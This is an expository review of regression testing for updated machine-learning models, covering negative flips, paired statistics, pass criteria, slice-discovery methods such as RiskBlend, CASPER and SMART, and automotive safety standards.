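Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, define a regression fault as an input $x$ with correct label $y$ for which

$$f(V_k, x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(V_{k+1}, x) \neq y,$$

where $f(V_k, x)$ is the old version's prediction and $f(V_{k+1}, x)$ is the new version's. Other researchers call this a negative flip.

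Suppose the tester has 200 umbrella photos, and an update reduces the number of errors from 60 to 44.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 132 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 24 | 36 |

If the tester had run the two versions on separate sets of 200 photos, the result would be inconclusive. The error rate falls from 30% to 22%, and the standard error of the difference is

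$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{200}} = 0.044,$$

so the improvement is only about 1.8 standard errors. But both versions saw the same photos, and the 168 photos on which they did equally well give no reason to prefer either one. Among the other 32, the new version was right on 24 and the old one on 8. If the versions were equally good, each of these photos would be like a coin toss, and the difference is

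$$\frac{24 - 8}{\sqrt{24 + 8}} = 2.8$$

standard errors. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 0.7% of the time.

The improvement is real, but the new detector misses eight people whom the old one found. The tester should look at these photos. If six of the eight show children, for instance, the update may have made the detector worse at finding children.

### Choosing a pass criterion

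If an update passes whenever the class shows no significant worsening, a small class will let almost any update through. Suppose 12 photos go from wrong to right and 12 go from right to wrong, so the error rate doesn't change. The 95% confidence interval still runs from 4.8 points better to 4.8 points worse. It is safer for the tester to set the largest acceptable worsening and pass the update only if the data rule out anything larger. If the same share of photos changed in each direction, ruling out a worsening of more than two points would take about 1,150 photos.

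Some classes need an absolute limit on the error rate instead. If the true error rate were 1%, a model would make no errors on 300 photos about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} = 0.049$). Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 photos from the slice with no failures, or about 475 with one. If the slice makes up 0.5% of ordinary data, finding 300 such photos means going through about 60,000 inputs.

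False alarms also become more likely as the number of tests grows. If a tester checks 50 classes and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless update will fail at least one test 92% of the time.

Whether an updated model passes a regression test can depend on the criterion used. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that perform a task by chaining four learned skills: reach, grasp, lift and place. They replaced one skill at a time and started the old and new versions from the same positions to compare them run by run. Replacing the reaching skill changed the chain's success rate by between −59 and +55 percentage points.

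An update counted as a regression under the reference verdict unless it raised the success rate, while the tests allowed a tolerance of five points. This difference probably partly explains why retesting the whole chain agreed with the reference verdict on only 75% of 48 updates. Testing only the new skill agreed equally often. Combining the two tests raised agreement to 81% and required half as much testing as retesting the whole chain every time.

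### Finding negative flips without checking every label

A tester can rerun a saved slice with the labels it already has, but any new examples added to the slice must be labeled. In Srinivasan and Raphael's example of a model that predicts whether patients will return to intensive care, a physician needs 10 to 15 minutes to check one prediction.

Their method, RiskBlend, ranks unlabelled inputs by how likely the update is to have broken them. It combines four signals:

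- how close the input is to negative flips in a labelled validation set
- how much the predicted probability changed
- whether the prediction crossed or came close to the threshold between the two answers
- how much the nearest training examples changed.

Srinivasan and Raphael tested RiskBlend on four tabular datasets about people, with five types of classifier and four kinds of simulated update. On average, a negative flip was 4% to 14% of the way down the ranking, depending on the dataset, compared with about 50% in a random order. This is a large improvement, but finding the flips would still take the physician a long time. In the hospital data, the average position was 7.6% of the way down a test set of about 20,000 records, or roughly record 1,550, and checking that far would take 260 to 390 hours.

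RiskBlend is useful for finding examples of negative flips, but not for estimating how common they are. It is designed to put inputs that are unusually likely to fail at the top of the ranking, so a tester who wants an error rate should check a random sample of the class instead.

### When the test software changes

A test's verdict can also change when the model hasn't. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano. Each of their 506 tests pairs a video of a physically possible event with a video of an impossible one, such as an object passing through a barrier. The test software uses the model's scores to pick the possible video.

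TetraState runs every test with four settings for how much video the model uses at a time. A test that passes with all four is a consistent pass, and one that passes with none is a consistent failure. If a test passes with one or three settings, its result depends on the setting. If it passes with two, the result is inconclusive. Across both models, 30% of the conclusive results depended on the setting, and another 126 tests were inconclusive.

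Huo and colleagues then made two changes to the test software for V-JEPA 2 without changing the model. One fixed a bug in how the software averaged scores. Accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 tests changed category, five for the worse and six for the better.

The other revision changed how the software combined scores from different parts of a video. Accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1% only because more tests became inconclusive and dropped out of the calculation. The number of tests with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226, and 114 tests got worse while 100 got better. A check that compared majority verdicts would have missed 43 of the 114 regressions, such as tests that went from four passes to three.

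V-JEPA 2 did about as well as guessing on these tests, so in many of the changes it may have switched from one arbitrary answer to another. A model that had learned the task might be more stable. Still, a tester should save the test software and its settings along with the regression class. If either has to change, the tester needs to rerun the old model with the new setup before comparing it with the new model.

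### CASPER: testing a few members of each slice

Rerunning every test is expensive when each one is a long task for an AI agent. Muse and colleagues designed CASPER to run only a few tests from each slice and find the slices where an update has made performance worse. They tried it on an agent that repairs software, using 500 reported problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is one test, which the agent passes if its repair passes all the software tests for that problem.

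1. CASPER takes the old version's results on all 500 problems, along with ten measurements from its logs. These include the share of steps the agent spent testing its work and whether it edited the same files as the accepted repair.
2. An evolutionary search divides the problems into slices of 5 to 19. It starts with random divisions, then repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It favours slices whose members nearly all passed or nearly all failed, and whose measurements are similar to one another and different from those of other slices.
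3. After an update, the new version attempts one to four problems from each slice.
4. Two classifiers, trained on earlier updates, predict whether each slice got worse, got better or stayed the same. They use the change in failure rate on the sampled problems and the share of the slice that CASPER sampled.
5. CASPER ranks the slices, with predicted regressions first. Within each category, it puts the slices where the agent's behaviour changed most at the top.

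Muse and colleagues tested CASPER on two model changes and two changes to the agent's instructions. To test each update, they trained the classifiers on the other three. The last two columns show how much CASPER's ranking improved on a random order in the share of damaged slices found, averaged over different stopping points in the list.

| Update | Problems solved, before and after | Slices that got worse | Share of these that the classifier recognised | Gain with 1 test per slice | Gain with 4 tests per slice |
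|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4%, 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 80% | 8% | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4%, 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 66% | 14% | 46% |
| New instructions for submitting a repair | 56.4%, 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 88% | 34% | 43% |
| New format for commands | 37.8%, 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 75% | 27% | 44% |

Three of the four updates improved the overall score, yet each of these made between 7 and 13 slices worse.

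One test per slice requires running 10% to 12% of the 500 problems, and four per slice requires 42% to 48%, so the large gains come with a saving of only about half the work. The percentages are also rough, because a random order should score about 0.5 on this measure over the whole list, but the paper's random baseline scored between 0.40 and 0.45.

The classifier missed between 12% and 34% of the damaged slices. It did worst on the Claude update, perhaps because the other three updates all started from Devstral. In the ranking experiments, half the slices in each set were damaged. After the Claude update only 7 of 52 were, so a developer would have to look through more undamaged slices than in the experiments.

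A more basic problem is that a slice counted as worse if it had even one more failure than before. Many slices consist of problems that the old version solved, and an agent may not solve the same problems each time. If an unchanged agent has a 3% chance of failing each problem it solved last time, a slice of ten solved problems will appear to get worse 26% of the time. Muse and colleagues turned off the language model's random sampling, which should reduce this effect, but they don't report rerunning an unchanged agent to see how much remained. Slices in which the old version failed every problem, on the other hand, can't get worse at all.

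CASPER's slices also lack a simple membership rule. They group problems by how the old agent worked, not by what the problems have in common, so a developer can't assign a new problem to a slice without first running the old agent on it. CASPER may be a good way to sample a large test suite, but a developer who wants to know whether the agent still repairs date-handling code, for example, would need a different grouping.

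### Do weak slices persist from one model to the next?

A regression class is most useful if later models tend to have the same weakness. In *Context-Aware Testing*, Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024) tested whether slices in a table of prostate cancer patients held up on unseen data. Their tool, SMART, gives a language model the task and the column names and asks it to suggest groups on which a predictor might fail. SMART then turns each suggestion into a rule, such as "aged 72 or over", and keeps the rules that the data supports.

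On unseen patients, accuracy on SMART's top slice differed from accuracy on everyone else by 37 percentage points for three types of model and 26 points for a fourth. For SliceLine's top slice, the gaps were 26 and 18 points. Without the check against data, SMART's gaps were only 17 and 9 points.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset. For most of the methods that Rauba and colleagues compared, the same three types of model had identical gaps, so those models probably made nearly the same predictions and provide little more evidence than one model would. The score is also an absolute difference, so it would be just as high for a slice on which the model did unusually well.

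HiBug2's results suggest that whether slices persist depends on how similar the models are. Chen and colleagues found that the worst slices of four sizes of the same pose-estimation model overlapped by 73% on average, compared with 31% for their bear classifiers, which had very different designs and training data. A routine update is probably more like switching between the pose models, while switching to another company's model may be more like switching between the bear classifiers. If so, many of the old slices would not cover the new model's worst weaknesses after a change of company.

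### Repairing one slice can damage others

Chen and colleagues also tested how repairing one slice affects others. Their bear classifier did badly on white, sitting teddy bears, so they trained it further on 20 new photos of them. They then measured its accuracy on the original validation photos.

| Photos | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
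| Weak slices that shared one of these attributes | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Weak slices that shared neither | 82.9% | 79.1% |

Chen and colleagues think the decline on the slices that shared neither attribute came from overfitting to the 20 new photos.

The drop in accuracy on other photos could easily outweigh the gain on the slice. A slice of only 16 photos could produce accuracies of exactly 50.0% and 87.5%, and the rise would then amount to six more correct answers. A 3.8-point drop across about 160 other photos would cancel that gain.

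This is consistent with the harmful blindspot repairs that Plumb and colleagues mention and with the small loss of overall accuracy after GEORGE's retraining. After repairing a slice, a developer should therefore rerun all the regression classes and the general test set, not just the class for that slice.

### What the road-vehicle standards require

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but leads the software to miss a pedestrian. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Khan explains that engineers working on driver-assistance systems can test known hazardous scenarios explicitly and look for unknown ones through systematic analysis, dedicated experiments or standard industry practices.

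Slice discovery could serve as one kind of systematic analysis. For example, once it reveals that a detector misses people with umbrellas, this becomes a known hazardous condition that developers can test with a regression class from then on.

According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the manufacturer must show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unsafe ones. ASAM describes this work as a repeated cycle of design, verification and validation. The standard itself (ISO, 2022) provides for updating the specification after a modification and evaluating the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios. This implies that engineers should retest those scenarios when they change the system, but not that they have to group them into slices.

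ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles and covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs. An August 2024 draft has sections on limiting such outputs and on choosing metrics and thresholds, where a pass criterion for a regression class would fit.

No published safety case seems to use discovered slices yet. Gannamaneni and colleagues come close. They identify weaknesses that a safety argument could use, but they do not make the argument. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the standard to an object detector, but it is a worked example and not a safety case for a car on the road.

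A safety case for the umbrella detector could use the miss rate measured on the regression class, provided the photos in that class represent what the car will encounter.

### Weaknesses that nobody has found

Even if a new version of the model passes a test on every known slice, it may perform as badly as before on undiscovered ones. There may be many of these, since Domino missed nearly two thirds of the weak slices in its own benchmark.

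SMART has the same problem. In a simulation with five possible weak groups, Rauba and colleagues found that SMART missed none of the weak groups when there was one, but 38% of them when there were three. SliceLine missed 25% and 70% in the same two cases.

An update can also create weaknesses that the old model didn't have. A collection of discovered slices, unlike a set of equivalence classes, covers only the kinds of input on which someone has already found failures. If the collection had contained only the white, sitting teddy bears, Chen and colleagues' repair would have looked like a complete success.

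After a major update, a developer needs to run slice discovery again on the new model's errors. Testers can also add classes based on the operational design domain, such as night, rain and partly hidden pedestrians, even if the current model handles them well.

### How repeated tuning wears out a test

A regression class becomes less informative each time developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the umbrella detector, all with a true error rate of 22%, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the 200 saved photos. If the versions' errors are independent, that version's measured error rate will be about 16.5% on average, but its expected error rate on new photos will still be 22%. Real versions share many of their errors, so the gap is usually smaller, but it grows as the team tries more versions.

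Training on the saved photos weakens the regression test more, because the model can memorise them without getting better at detecting people with umbrellas. Training on near copies, such as other frames from the same video, can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues avoided this by taking their 20 training photos from a separate collection.

A tester can divide the examples in a slice into two parts, let developers use one freely, and save the other for release decisions. If the model fails on the reserved part and the team tunes it until it passes, that part has become development data too. The tester then has to collect new examples, which is much easier if the slice is defined by a written rule than if it is a cluster from an old model.
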